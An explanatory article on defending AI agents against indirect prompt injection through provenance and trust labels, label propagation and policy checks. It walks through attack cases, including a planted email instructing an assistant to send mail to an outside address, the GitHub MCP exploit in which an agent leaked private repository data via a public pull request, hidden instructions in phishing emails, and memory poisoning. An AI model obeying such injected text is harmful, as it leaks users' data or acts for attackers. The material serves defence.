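# Classifying the trustworthiness of an AI agent's data sources and isolating untrusted content

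## Why an agent needs to know where its inputs come from

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop and connects to tools, which are functions that search a mailbox, open a web page, edit a file, send a message or make a payment. Much of what an agent reads comes from people other than its user, and some of those people may be hostile. One family of defences borrows from information-flow control, a long-established method in computer security. The program around the model labels each piece of data by where it came from, keeps the label attached as the data moves, and checks the label before the agent takes an action that changes something or sends data out. Some versions also hand the least trustworthy text to a separate model that has no tools. Here, "untrusted" text is text that somebody with no right to direct the agent could have written, even if it is true and harmless.

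### The agent loop and the single stream of text

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The program combines its standing instructions and the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request to call a tool, with the tool's name and arguments. The program runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model returns an answer, which can take hundreds of calls. Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one, so a web page fetched early on stays in the prompt at every later step, unless the program condenses the history to save space. Because the program runs the tools, not the model, the program can also refuse a call.

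Developers see this history as a list of messages, each with a role such as system, user, assistant or tool. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that the software joins these messages into one string at each turn of the loop and feeds it to the model, which handles it as a sequence of tokens (short pieces of text, each with a number). The system text, the user's request and the body of a stranger's email are all in the same sequence.

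David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts language models with databases. Text typed into a web form can end up running as a database command, but programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which specifies which part is the command so that the database engine never executes the rest. A language model has no equivalent, because all it does is predict the next token from the text so far. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) similarly describes standard models as having no built-in notion of a source's authority, so that they must infer from wording alone what to obey. That slightly overstates it, since the sequence also contains role markers, and developers train models to give some roles more weight. But the markers are only more tokens, so they make a model more likely to follow the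 right source without enforcing it.

### Indirect prompt injection

The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022 for the mixing of trusted and untrusted text in one prompt. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, then introduced the indirect form, in which the attacker plants instructions in material that the victim's system is likely to retrieve, without touching the system itself. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) sets out the parties: a user with a legitimate task, an agent acting for that user, and an outside source that the agent consults. The attacker controls part of that source and gains influence over the agent through it, despite having no authority over the agent.

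The running example here comes from Costa and colleagues. A user asks an email assistant to summarise recent emails about the progress of Project X and send the summary to the user's manager. Most of the emails come from the user's coworkers, but one comes from an attacker and contains an instruction to send the top email in the mailbox to an outside address.

The attack works through the agent's ordinary loop. The model requests a mailbox search, the program runs it, and the results, including the hostile email, are added to the prompt. The model then has to choose its next tool call based on a text that contains two requests to send an email, one from the user and one from the attacker. Removing the email tool or the agent's access to the mailbox would stop the attack, but it would also prevent the agent from completing the user's task.

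Emails of this kind are already in circulation. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Barracuda analysed in October 2026. Each message carried a password-protected attachment for the human reader and hidden instructions for any AI assistant that might summarise the inbox. The sample also looked legitimate to the usual filters because its sender and recipient addresses matched the same mailbox and it came from a public-sector domain. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

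### Provenance, integrity and confidentiality

Provenance, integrity and confidentiality are easy to confuse. Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from and what it was derived from, for example that a paragraph is the body of a message that arrived on Tuesday from a certain address, through the mail tool. Integrity is how far the data is protected from influence by people who should not steer the agent. Confidentiality concerns who may read it. Costa and colleagues treat an integrity label as the set of people who could have written the data and a confidentiality label as the set of people allowed to read it. In practice, two levels for each label (trusted or untrusted, public or secret) are often enough.

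Integrity and confidentiality vary independently. Costa and colleagues give the examples of a corporate database search, which returns confidential, trusted data, and a public web search, which returns public, untrusted data. The other two combinations are just as common. A company's own press release is trusted and public, while a stranger's email with a draft contract attached is untrusted and may well be confidential.

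Provenance is evidence for both labels but doesn't determine either. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that authentication establishes where content came from, not whether it is safe or correct. For example, a valid signature can show that a progress report came from a colleague's account, but not whether a thief was using the account that day. Someone still has to decide whether that colleague should be able to make the assistant send mail.

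Confidentiality can also fail without an attacker. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a post on building these labels into real products, describes a user, Alex, who asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. One email, from Priya, contains a preview of the quarterly sales, and another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but isn't allowed to see them early. An agent trying to be helpful could pass Priya's numbers to Marco.

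### Who can write to each input

An agent's prompt contains more than the request and the search results. In Codex, according to Bolin, OpenAI's server supplies the system message, and the program on the user's machine supplies the list of tools and further instructions. After these, the prompt contains a description of the agent's permissions, instructions from several configuration sources, a note on the working directory and the user's message. Some of the tools come from servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside services, and those servers can change the tools they offer during a conversation.

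| Input | Who can write to it |
|---|---|
| System message and built-in instructions | The model's provider and the agent's developer |
| Configuration and instruction files | The user or the user's organisation, and anyone else with write access to the files |
| The user's message | The user, plus the author of anything the user pastes in |
| Tool names and descriptions | The developer, or whoever runs the connected MCP server |
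| Emails | Anyone who has the address |
| Web pages | The site's owner, and anyone who can post there |
| Bug reports on a public code repository | Anyone with an account |
| Files in a private repository or shared folder | Everyone with write access |
| The agent's saved memory | The agent, and through it anyone whose text swayed the agent when it saved the entry |

Costa and colleagues assume that user messages, system messages and tool descriptions are all trusted. That is a reasonable starting point, but the table shows where it can fail. Greshake and colleagues describe an exploit in which an attacker's website adds an instruction to text that a visitor copies, and the visitor unknowingly pastes it into a chatbot. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses a similar attack on the memory of ChatGPT's desktop app. An untrusted document or website planted instructions in the app's saved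 memories, and the app then read them back as the user's own preferences and kept sending the user's conversations to the attacker's server.

The email row is hard to label because one mailbox search returns messages by many authors in a single tool result. A label for the whole mailbox gives little information about any one message in it.

### The lethal trifecta and the GitHub case

As a quick test, Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, considers an agent open to data theft if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The email assistant has all three through a single account, since the mailbox is private, strangers can write to it, and the assistant can send mail.

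The best-known demonstration came in May 2025 from Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner, two researchers at the security company Invariant Labs. *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack using the official MCP server of GitHub, the site where programmers store and discuss code. The server lets an agent work with a user's repositories (project folders). The test user had several private repositories and a public one, where anyone could file an issue such as a bug report. The researchers filed a malicious issue in the public repository, and the user then asked an agent running on Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues there. The agent read the malicious issue, then read the private repositories and opened a pull request (a proposed change to the code) in the public repository, where anyone could see it. The pull request contained the names of private projects, the user's plan to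 move to South America and the user's salary.

GitHub's server did not malfunction, and the user had permission to make each of the calls. Invariant Labs stress that GitHub could not have fixed the problem by patching the server. By default, the Claude application asked users to confirm each tool call, but many users choose to allow every call and stop watching.

The theft depends on all three conditions. If only the owner could file issues, the attacker would have no way in. Without the private repositories, there would be nothing worth stealing, and an agent that could not post in public could read the salary but not leak it. Invariant Labs proposed limiting the agent to one repository per session, which separates the hostile issue from the private files. This rule is crude because it also blocks legitimate work that spans two repositories. For the same case, Microsoft instead labels the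 issue untrusted and the private files private, and a policy stops an agent that has read both from posting to a public channel. The agent can still read everything, and the program blocks only the pull request. Jobs that stay within public repositories, or within private ones, run without interruption.

The trifecta is a rule about data theft, but injected instructions can do other harm. In one of Barracuda's examples, described by Mascellino, an attacker hides instructions in an invoice email so that the AI summarising it will add a fake urgent task to change a supplier's payment details. The attacker hopes an employee will then wire them money. This scheme needs no private data or outgoing channel. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel of Pillar Security finds the trifecta helpful for limiting damage, along with Meta's related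 "Rule of two", which allows no more than two of the properties in a session without human approval. But Fogel adds that researchers have already shown attacks that work with only two present.

### Why scanning the text gives no guarantee

An agent that ignores where text came from and inspects only what it says can miss attacks. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) finds that widely used open-source scanners rely on some mix of handwritten patterns, classifiers trained on known attacks, and lookups that compare new text with stored malicious prompts. Patterns miss paraphrases and other languages, informed attackers can get around the classifiers, and lookups cannot recognise attacks unlike those in their store. Combining detectors helps. In a small trial, one detector's catch rate fell from 100 per cent to zero against inputs tailored to beat it, while the full stack of detectors caught all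 twenty.

Skilled attackers also avoid suspicious wording. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, built 4,200 pairs of professional emails that differed in a single clause. In one version the clause was a claim that the assistant already had authority to act; in the other it was a neutral request. Two of Meta's Prompt Guard scanners scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The scanners were built to catch phrases that override instructions, so the test is arguably unfair to them, but attackers can choose to leave such phrases out. Whether a claim of authority is true depends on what the user delegated, and that information is not in the message. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) likens detecting these attacks to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

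Even a scanner that catches most attacks gives weak protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If it stops 95 per cent of attacks and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of twenty hostile emails gets through is about 64 per cent (1 − 0.95²⁰). Willison calls 95 per cent "very much a failing grade" in web security. A scanner is still worth having because it can reduce the number of attacks that reach the model, but it cannot provide a rule that holds regardless of what an email contains.

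### From label to action

Defences based on provenance put the rule in the program around the model. For the Project X request, the full sequence runs as follows.

1. Label. When the mail tool returns its results, the program marks each message for integrity and confidentiality. The hostile email is untrusted. In a simple set-up so is every other email, including the colleagues' honest reports.
2. Carry the label. A summary of untrusted emails is itself untrusted, and paraphrasing does not wash the label off.
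3. Isolate. The program keeps the email text away from the planner, the model that reads the user's request and chooses tool calls, and gives it to a quarantined model, which has no tools, to summarise.
4. Release. The program limits what comes back. The planner may receive only a placeholder that stands for the summary, which it can pass along without reading, or a short answer in a fixed form such as yes or no.
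5. Check. Before any email leaves, the program compares the labels with its rule for sending. One rule that Costa and colleagues suggest demands a trusted origin for the decision to send and for the recipient, but lets the body of the message depend on untrusted text. The user named the manager, so the summary can go, provided the manager may read what is in it. An address taken from the hostile email would fail the check, even though a false sentence from the same email could still reach the manager inside the summary.

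## How trust labels combine, spread and govern actions

A summary of five emails draws on all five, so the program needs a rule that combines their labels into one. Computer security has had such rules since the 1970s. Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) puts labels in an order and lets data flow only one way along it. Kenneth Biba's 1977 integrity model ranks both programs and data by integrity. In its strict form, a program cannot read data ranked below it or write to data ranked above it.

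An email assistant could not work under Biba's strict rule, because it could not open any email from strangers. A looser variant, the low-water mark, lets a program read anything but then lowers the program's rank to that of the lowest-ranking data it has read. Agents that track labels work similarly. The assistant can read the hostile email about Project X, but after that it may no longer take certain actions.

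### Lattices and joins

A lattice is a set of labels with an order from less to more restrictive, in which any two labels have a join. The join is the least restrictive label that is still at least as restrictive as both. In the usual notation, x ⊑ y means that data labelled x may flow to a place labelled y, and x ⊔ y is the join of x and y. (A full lattice also has an operation in the opposite direction, but Costa and colleagues note that label tracking can do without it.)

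The simplest integrity lattice has two labels, with trusted ⊑ untrusted. Trusted data may go wherever untrusted data may go, but not the reverse, and the join of the two labels is untrusted. For confidentiality, the order is public ⊑ secret, and the join is secret. "Untrusted" is the higher integrity label because higher labels carry more restrictions.

Pairing the two lattices gives four labels, from (trusted, public) at the bottom to (untrusted, secret) at the top. The two in the middle, (trusted, secret) and (untrusted, public), are not comparable, since each is stricter in one respect. Their join is (untrusted, secret). So an agent that reads a trusted, secret payroll file and then an untrusted, public web page ends up with a context that is both untrusted and secret, the same dangerous combination as in the GitHub theft.

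A label has to be a set of people, rather than one of two levels, to show that a document is secret from Marco but not from Priya.

| Kind of label | Values | How two labels combine |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity, two levels | Trusted or untrusted | Untrusted if either one is |
| Confidentiality, two levels | Public or secret | Secret if either one is |
| Confidentiality by readers | The people who may read the data | Intersection: only those in both sets |
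| Integrity by writers | The people who could have written the data | Union: everyone in either set |

When texts are combined, the set of permitted readers shrinks because a person may read the result only if they may read every part. The set of possible writers grows because anyone who could have written one part could have influenced the whole. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text derived from both. If the same sets list possible writers instead, all four could have influenced the derived text.

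Microsoft gives the example of Alex, whose agent is answering emails from Priya and Marco. Priya's email, which contains the sales figures, is labeled with its readers, {Alex, Priya}. Marco's is labeled {Alex, Marco}. Once the agent has read both, any reply it writes has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}. Marco is not in that set, so the agent may not send him the reply on its own. If Priya had copied Marco in, the label would be {Alex, Priya, Marco} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex, Marco}, and the agent could send him the reply.

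The calculation doesn't depend on what the reply contains. A two-word thank-you to Marco would also have the label {Alex}, and the program would hold it back. It would also hold back a reply to Priya about her own figures, because the agent has read Marco's email, which Priya isn't allowed to read. An agent that handled each email in a fresh conversation would avoid both problems.

Joins are easy to reason about because neither order nor repetition matters. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a label-tracking system with built-in ways to recover from a blocked call. It proves that the label of a run is its starting label joined with the label of every result the agent has taken in. (The paper puts the most restrictive label at the bottom of the order instead of the top, but the arithmetic is the same.) An attacker therefore gains nothing by splitting a message up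 or by controlling the order in which the agent reads things. The label can also change only a limited number of times, which for the four paired labels is at most twice in a run of any length.

### How a label moves through a run

Costa and colleagues, whose full system is called FIDES, first add labels to an ordinary agent loop. The program does the following.

1. It labels the system message and the user's request, by default as trusted and public.
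2. It keeps a context label next to the conversation history. This is the join of the labels of all messages so far, and each new message can raise it but never lower it.
3. It sends the history to the model and gives the model's response the context label. It has no reliable way to tell which messages the response depends on, so it assumes that all of them count.
4. If the response is a request for a tool call, it gives that same label to the choice of tool and to every argument.
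5. It checks the call against a policy, and ends the run if the call fails.
6. It runs the tool and labels the result. The result's label is the join of the call's label, the arguments' labels and the labels of all stored data that the tool may read. Anything the tool may have written gets this label too. The result then joins the history, and the loop returns to step 2.

The rule for results applies even when the data itself is trusted, because an attacker can still affect which data the agent retrieves. For example, an attacker's email might lead the agent to search the company handbook for a particular phrase. Every page that comes back is genuine, but the attacker has chosen which pages the model reads next, and the call's label records that influence.

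For the Project X request, with two levels and with all email counted as untrusted, the labels develop like this:

| Event | Label of the new item | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for a summary to go to the manager | Trusted, public | Trusted, public |
| The model requests a mailbox search | Trusted, public | Trusted, public |
| The mail tool returns the emails | Untrusted, secret | Untrusted, secret |
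| The model requests that the summary be sent | Untrusted, secret | Untrusted, secret |

If the policy requires a trusted origin for any outgoing email, the program blocks the last call, even if the model ignored the attack and wrote an accurate summary to the right person. The defence therefore doesn't depend on the model's judgement, but it also blocks a lot of legitimate work.

A program can attach labels more finely than this. Costa and colleagues allow a separate label on each part of a structured result, so one mailbox search can return ten emails with ten labels. The basic loop immediately loses this precision because it adds all ten emails to the history, and the context's label becomes the join of their labels. The experimental version in GitHub's command-line agent, which Microsoft describes, also keeps one context label, updates it after every tool result and attaches it to every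 call.

A similar rule can cover shell commands. One command line may start several programs that read files and pass data to each other, which makes exact tracking difficult. *Flowsh* (2026) describes a command shell for agents that computes a single label for the whole command line by joining the agent's context label with the labels of everything the command reads. The shell puts that label on the command's output and on every file the command creates or changes.

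### The two policies

Labels change nothing until the program compares them with a policy. Costa and colleagues give two basic ones.

The trusted-action policy covers consequential actions, which are tool calls that change something or send data out. It permits such a call only if the join of the call's label and all its arguments' labels is trusted. The permitted-flow policy covers calls that send data through a channel, such as an email or a group chat. It permits such a call only if everyone who can read the channel is in the data's reader set.

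The permitted-flow policy does not stop prompt injection by itself. An injected instruction can still make the agent send an email, but the email can contain only information its recipients are already allowed to read. This restriction would have stopped the GitHub theft, but not Barracuda's invoice scam, which doesn't depend on leaking private data.

The trusted-action policy has the opposite gap, because it lets the agent release secrets as long as no untrusted data influenced the decision. Declassification means releasing data to people whom its label excludes. Users often want this, such as when a manager asks an agent to share a draft with someone new. Declassification is robust if an attacker cannot cause it. Costa and colleagues observe that enforcing the trusted-action policy alone amounts to a form of robust declassification, because any release that violates the reader sets happens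 in a trusted context and "can be assumed to be intentional".

Microsoft has written a policy of this kind for posting to a channel in Teams, its workplace chat. If the context label is trusted, the program allows the post. Otherwise, it looks up the channel's current members and checks whether they are all permitted to read the message. If they are, the program allows the post. If not, it asks the user whether to post and lists the people who would gain access.

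In the sample call, the message announces that a new model will come out on Friday. The context is untrusted, and only two people are permitted to read the message. The program would post it automatically in a channel containing only those two people, but would ask the user first if the channel had a third member.

This compromise is sensible, but it is looser than enforcing either basic policy on every call. An attacker can still make the agent post to a channel if all its members are allowed to read the text, and that post could be a fake payment request. In a trusted context, the program doesn't check reader sets at all. If Alex's company counts all internal email as trusted, Priya's and Marco's messages leave the context trusted, and a policy built like the Teams one would let the agent send Marco the sales figures. Costa and colleagues warn that models misread users' intentions even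 when all the data is trusted, so the policy may be wrong to assume that a release in a trusted context is intentional.

Enforcing both policies on every call closes these gaps, but the manager who wants to share the draft then has to wait for somebody to approve an exception. Whether it is worse to wrongly allow a call or wrongly block one depends on the tool. Payments should probably be subject to the full trusted-action policy, but blocking a chat message among people who all have access anyway may do more harm than it prevents.

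Tools that only read data can need a check too. A web search changes nothing in the user's files, but the query goes to an outside server, and an attacker could cause it to contain a secret. Microsoft suggests deriving simple policies from the descriptions that MCP tools can carry. The program would always allow a read-only tool that accesses only a closed set of systems. It would allow a read-only tool that reaches the open internet only if all its arguments are public, and it might ask the user to review every call to a destructive tool.

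Before a tool runs, the policy check also has to account for the data the tool will read. Kravchenko and colleagues give the example of a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it outside the company in one call. The context may be entirely public before the call, so a program that checks only the current label approves it, and the ledger's label is added only after the email has been sent. Their system therefore works out what label the context would have after the tool reads the data it declares, and applies the policy to that label. Since a tool may return different data from what it declared, the system checks the actual result again before adding it to the context.

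### Label creep

Suppose the user then asks the assistant, in the same conversation, to book a meeting room for Friday. The request is harmless and comes straight from the user, but the program refuses it under the trusted-action policy. The hostile email is still in the prompt, so the context label remains untrusted for this and every later step.

The problem, known as label creep, is older than language models. A rule from 1969 raised every file a person opened to the highest security level that person had open. If someone writing a secret report checked a spelling, the shared dictionary became secret, and the next person with a higher clearance raised it again. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* uses the term "label explosion" for the end state, in which every piece of data carries every label. According to the paper, this can't yet be avoided when a model mixes several sources, because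 the output has to be assumed to carry all of their labels.

Kravchenko and colleagues prove that if a call fails because the context is too untrusted or has too few permitted readers, reading more documents cannot make it pass. Each new document either leaves the label unchanged or makes it more restrictive. The call can proceed only if someone approves an exception or a component the designers trust transforms the data, for instance by removing secrets. A program can also avoid the problem by keeping untrusted text out of the main context, as FIDES does with placeholders.

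Splitting the work among several agents might help, since each has its own context. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) tested how much it helps, using a simulator with no language model. In most experiments, a task consisted of 20 tool calls, some of which depended on the results of others, and the simulator divided the calls among five or more agents. Some calls introduced a "high" label. An agent that received this label, from a tool or another agent, kept it for the rest of the run. The researchers measured the share of all calls that introduced the high label or ran under it.

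How far labels spread depended on how the agents were connected. With four sensitive calls among five agents, a star, in which messages pass through a central coordinator, had about 5 percentage points more high-label calls than the best possible wiring. The excess was about 4 points for a hierarchy and about 3 for a ring. A full mesh, where every agent can contact every other directly, had almost no excess, because agents pick up the label of any sensitive message they relay and a mesh needs no relays. Across nine layouts, labels tended to spread less when direct links were denser (rank correlation −0.96).

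Adding agents also reduced the spread, and so did giving all the sensitive tools to a few of them. But direct links need monitoring too, and a mesh grows from 10 links with five agents to 190 with twenty.

Labels still spread a good deal under the ideal wiring, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that design alone cannot prevent label creep. That conclusion is sound within their model, which has no way to lower a label. However, their percentages measure how far labels spread, not how much work an agent fails to do. A sensitive call counts as a loss even if the user wanted it, so four sensitive calls out of twenty put the measure at 20 per cent before any label has spread. A real policy would also refuse only some of the calls that run under a high label.

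Finer labels are another possible remedy. *AgentKernel* (2026) compares two ways to label what an agent remembers from a session. Giving every item the worst label in the session misses no taint, but all items then share one label, which makes the method impractical for an agent in daily conversation with its user. Giving each item only the labels of the passages that support it keeps far more usable, but the system must identify those passages correctly. An attacker can write text that blurs the boundaries between sources, so an item may end up with a cleaner label than it should.

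### Passing on only the labels that mattered

The basic loop assumes that every message influences every response, which is often false. Suppose someone asks how many people live in New York City, and a web search returns a reliable page that gives 8.4 million and a doubtful one that gives about 8 million. The model answers 8.4 million, which it could have done from the reliable page alone, but the conservative rule still labels the answer untrusted.

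Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, propose to pass on only the labels of the inputs that were needed. Their method first runs the model on all the documents to get an answer. It then picks a more permissive label, sets aside every document whose label is too high for it, and calculates how probable the same answer is when the model has only the remaining documents. The measure is perplexity, which is low when a text is probable under the model and high when it is not. With utility U defined as negative perplexity, the test is

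U(answer, all documents) − U(answer, remaining documents) ≤ λ

where λ is the loss that the designer is willing to accept. If the answer passes, the method tries a more permissive label still. When it can go no further, it discards the original answer, runs the model again on the remaining documents only, and returns the new answer with the new label.

The second run makes the method safe. The probability test only estimates influence, and a hostile document might well distort that estimate. But the prompt that produces the final answer leaves out the hostile document, so its text cannot steer that answer. If the estimate is wrong, the user gets a worse answer, but an attacker's instructions still can't shape an answer that is labelled trusted.

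This would work well for the Project X request if the company trusts its own staff's emails. The program would drop the stranger's email, rewrite the summary from the colleagues' reports, and label the new summary trusted. If all email counts as untrusted, the program has no trusted reports to use, so the summary stays labeled untrusted.

Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on three sets of questions, using Llama 2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters.

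- Each question in an artificial set came with 14 documents, every one with its own label, which gives about 16,000 possible combinations. The method found exactly the right labels for 86 per cent of the questions. Asking the larger model directly which documents it had used gave the right labels for only 13 per cent.
- A set of 3,465 questions about paired news articles, one reliable and one not, contained 647 questions for which the conservative label was too strict. With the smaller model, the method corrected 57 per cent of these, and with the larger one 39 per cent.
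- In 40 short agent conversations, the label could be improved in 20. The method improved it in 17 of those with the smaller model and 19 with the larger. In the cases where improvement was possible, the rewritten answers matched the reference answers about as well as the originals did.

On the news articles, the most realistic of the three sets, the method left more than 40 per cent of the avoidable restrictions in place. In about 23 per cent of the cases where the smaller model's label improved, the method had wrongly dropped an article that the correct answer needed. The results also depended heavily on λ, and the best value differed between sets. These models are old, and newer ones would probably score differently, but the safety argument does not depend on the model.

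The method requires extra model calls. With two labels it needs only a few, but when many labels are incomparable, the number can grow exponentially with the number of documents. An attacker can also plant distracting material that prevents the label from improving, which leaves the agent as restricted as it was under the conservative rule. The method cannot help with tasks that require using untrusted text, such as acting on a customer's complaint.

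More recent proposals estimate influence directly. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) passes taint on when one piece of text causally contributes to another, and gives each taint label a confidence score between 0 and 1. DAPLab's *GIF* (2026) measures how strongly parts of the input affect the output. Such measurements could provide more information than a yes-or-no label, but they do not by themselves remove the untrusted text from the prompt. If a designer treats everything below some score as clean, an attacker can aim for just below it, and there is no second run to catch the mistake. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* still lists tracking labels through a model as an open research problem, and suggests work on graded labels, experiments that remove or alter inputs, and the model's internal workings.

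### What has been proved

Costa and colleagues show that their loop can enforce explicit secrecy, a property that means no operation copies a secret, or anything calculated from it, into a public place. Under this property, if two versions of the stored data differ only in their secrets, running the same sequence of operations on both leaves their public parts identical.

Explicit secrecy assumes the same sequence of operations, but in practice secrets may affect which operations the agent chooses. Suppose an agent reads a private salary file and then opens a shared calendar only if the salary is above a certain level. A colleague who can see when the agent opened the calendar learns something about the salary, even though the agent copied no figure into it. Computer scientists call this an implicit flow, and explicit secrecy permits it. The proof also assumes the model is deterministic and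 leaves out side channels such as timing.

The stronger property is noninterference, which dates from 1982. It requires that changing the secrets does not affect anything a public observer can see, including which operations take place. For integrity, it requires that changing the untrusted inputs does not affect anything labelled trusted. Costa and colleagues rejected noninterference as too restrictive. In their loop, once the agent has used a tool that may read something secret, noninterference would come close to banning every tool that may write something public.

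Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) still prove a form of it in *The LLMbda Calculus*. Their calculus is a small programming language for writing agents. Every value in it has a label, and so does the conversation with the model. A program-counter label also records which data has influenced the choice of the current step. If a program branches on a secret, everything it does inside that branch counts as secret. Programs can also copy a conversation, use the copy for a sensitive question and then discard it, so the main conversation stays clean. *SPA* (2026) uses a program-counter label as well. When an agent loops over a list of untrusted emails, each step inside the loop takes on the list's label, even if the step uses none of the text.

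Garby and colleagues found a gap in the label tracking of CaMeL, a system in which a model writes a program and an interpreter tracks labels while running it. In a simplified example, the program sets a public flag that means "rich" and clears it only if the account balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips the branch that clears the flag, so the interpreter has no assignment to label and the flag stays public. The program can then send an email because the flag is set, and anyone who receives the email learns that the balance is high. The calculus prevents this leak by stopping any run in which a secret-dependent branch tries to change a public conversation.

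Their main theorem compares the probabilities of public results rather than single results, because models' outputs are random. A run may also never finish, or may stop because it broke a rule, and whether this happens can depend on a secret. The theorem allows only this difference. The statistical distance between the public results for two different secrets is at most the average of the two probabilities of not finishing. If 10 per cent of runs fail to finish with one secret and 2 per cent with another, the distance is at most 0.06. If every run finishes, the public results have the same probabilities for both secrets.

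The theorem covers every program in the language, including programs that the model writes during a run, and the researchers checked the proof in Lean, a proof assistant. A second theorem shows that a program can deliberately relabel untrusted data as trusted without weakening the protection of secrets. An agent can still do useful work under these restrictions. The team wrote one in the calculus and allowed it to relabel some data in this way, and it completed three quarters of a benchmark's banking tasks with two of the three models tried.

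Refusals can still leak information. Chinaei (2026) points out in *Causality Laundering* that an agent that sees the program deny a request can learn from the denial, for instance that a protected record exists. One refusal reveals little, and proofs like the one for the calculus tolerate that much, but repeated refusals can reveal more. Garby and colleagues note that CaMeL's interpreter sits inside an ordinary, untracked retry loop, so an attacker who can keep triggering retries could extract a secret one bit at a time. Their own agent keeps its retries inside the tracked language and practises on simulated tools before it accesses real data.

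All of these results assume that the initial labels are correct. Siddiqui and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, and Garby and colleagues rely on the tool developer to label each source correctly. The theorems still hold if the mail tool marks the hostile email as trusted, but the context then stays trusted and the email to the attacker passes the trusted-action check.

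## How an input gets its first label

The proofs about label tracking assume that a developer has already assigned the initial labels. To assign them, a program needs evidence that an attacker can't supply just by choosing the right words, so an opening line such as "this message comes from your IT department" doesn't qualify. Programs mostly rely on four kinds of evidence: the channel that delivered the data, the authenticated author, any review the content has passed, and the field a value occupies within a record.

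### What each kind of evidence establishes

The channel through which a piece of text arrived is the easiest evidence to get, because the program around the model can always record which function produced the text, such as keyboard input, the mail tool or a web fetch. The channel limits who could have written the text but doesn't identify the writer. It can also make text seem more trustworthy than it is, as when a user pastes hostile text into a message.

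Authentication identifies the account that submitted an input. On GitHub, for example, it shows which account filed an issue, but not whether the account's owner wrote the text. Dependabot, GitHub's bot for updating software dependencies, opens pull requests under its own name and copies the dependency's release notes into the description, so the text may come from a stranger who maintains a small library.

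Review is evidence about the content itself. A merged pull request shows that a maintainer with the right permission accepted the change, but not that the maintainer looked for instructions aimed at an agent, which can hide in a code comment or a test file that nobody reads closely. The review also covers only the version that the maintainer saw.

An input's label depends partly on which field it comes from, because different people and systems write different parts of the same record. In an email, the recipient's mail server records the arrival time, while the sender writes the subject, display name, body and attachment names. In a GitHub issue, GitHub sets the number, the reporter writes the title and body, and maintainers add tags. A date or number also leaves little room for instructions, but an attacker can still influence its value. For example, an attacker can't directly write an email's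 arrival time but can choose when to send the email.

The hostile email about Project X is untrusted on all four counts. It came through the mail tool from an outside address without review, and the instruction is in the body. The colleagues' progress reports are harder to label because the label depends on whether colleagues really sent them.

### What email authentication confirms

Anyone can type any address into the From line of an email, so mail systems use three checks on the sender.

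- SPF (Sender Policy Framework) lets the owner of a domain publish a list of the servers that may send its mail. The receiving server compares the machine that delivered the message with the list. It looks up the domain in the envelope address, which mail servers use among themselves and which readers don't normally see.
- DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) adds a digital signature over the body and some of the headers. The receiving server fetches the public key from the signing domain's records. A valid signature shows that the domain signed those parts and that nobody has changed them since.
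- DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) connects these results to the address the reader sees. A message passes if SPF or DKIM succeeds for a domain that matches the one in the From line. The domain's owner also publishes what receivers should do with messages that fail.

A pass confirms only the part of the address after the @ sign. Whether a message from Ana's work address comes from Ana depends on how her company controls its mailboxes, and a pass for a free mail provider shows only that one of its many customers sent the message. None of the checks tests the sender's intent. A hostile email will pass all three if the attacker sends it from a domain they have registered and set up properly, or from a colleague's account they have taken over. An honest colleague might also forward a thread with the attacker's text further down.

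A failed SPF or DKIM check is also weak evidence. Ordinary forwarding causes SPF to fail because the forwarding server isn't on the original domain's list of permitted servers, and a mailing list that adds a footer breaks the DKIM signature.

The checks are still useful for labelling. Without them, the From line can't support any label above "anyone could have written this". A DMARC pass for the company's own domain narrows the possible senders to people and systems that can send the company's mail. The program has to take the result from the header that its own mail server added, because a sender can forge a header that shows a pass. The company then has to decide whether everyone with a company mailbox should be able to steer the assistant.

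### GitHub's integrity filtering

GitHub's Agentic Workflows let maintainers describe a job, such as sorting new bug reports, in plain English and have an agent do it automatically on GitHub's servers. GitHub (2026) opened the product to public preview in June. The product's integrity filter uses most of the evidence described above.

The agent reads GitHub through a gateway, a separate program that holds the credentials. When a tool call returns issues, comments or pull requests, the gateway calculates an integrity level for each item. It removes and logs every item below the minimum the maintainers chose, then passes the rest to the model.

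Unlike FIDES, this filter works much like Biba's strict rule, because the agent never reads an item below the minimum. This avoids label creep, but the agent can't help with anything the filter hides.

The levels run from merged at the top to blocked at the bottom.

| Level | Which items get it |
|---|---|
| Merged | Merged pull requests and commits on the default branch, whoever wrote them |
| Approved | Items by owners, members and collaborators; pull requests from a branch inside a public repository; everything in a private repository; items by recognised bots |
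| Unapproved | Items by contributors and first-time contributors |
| None | Everything else, including items by accounts with no link to the repository |
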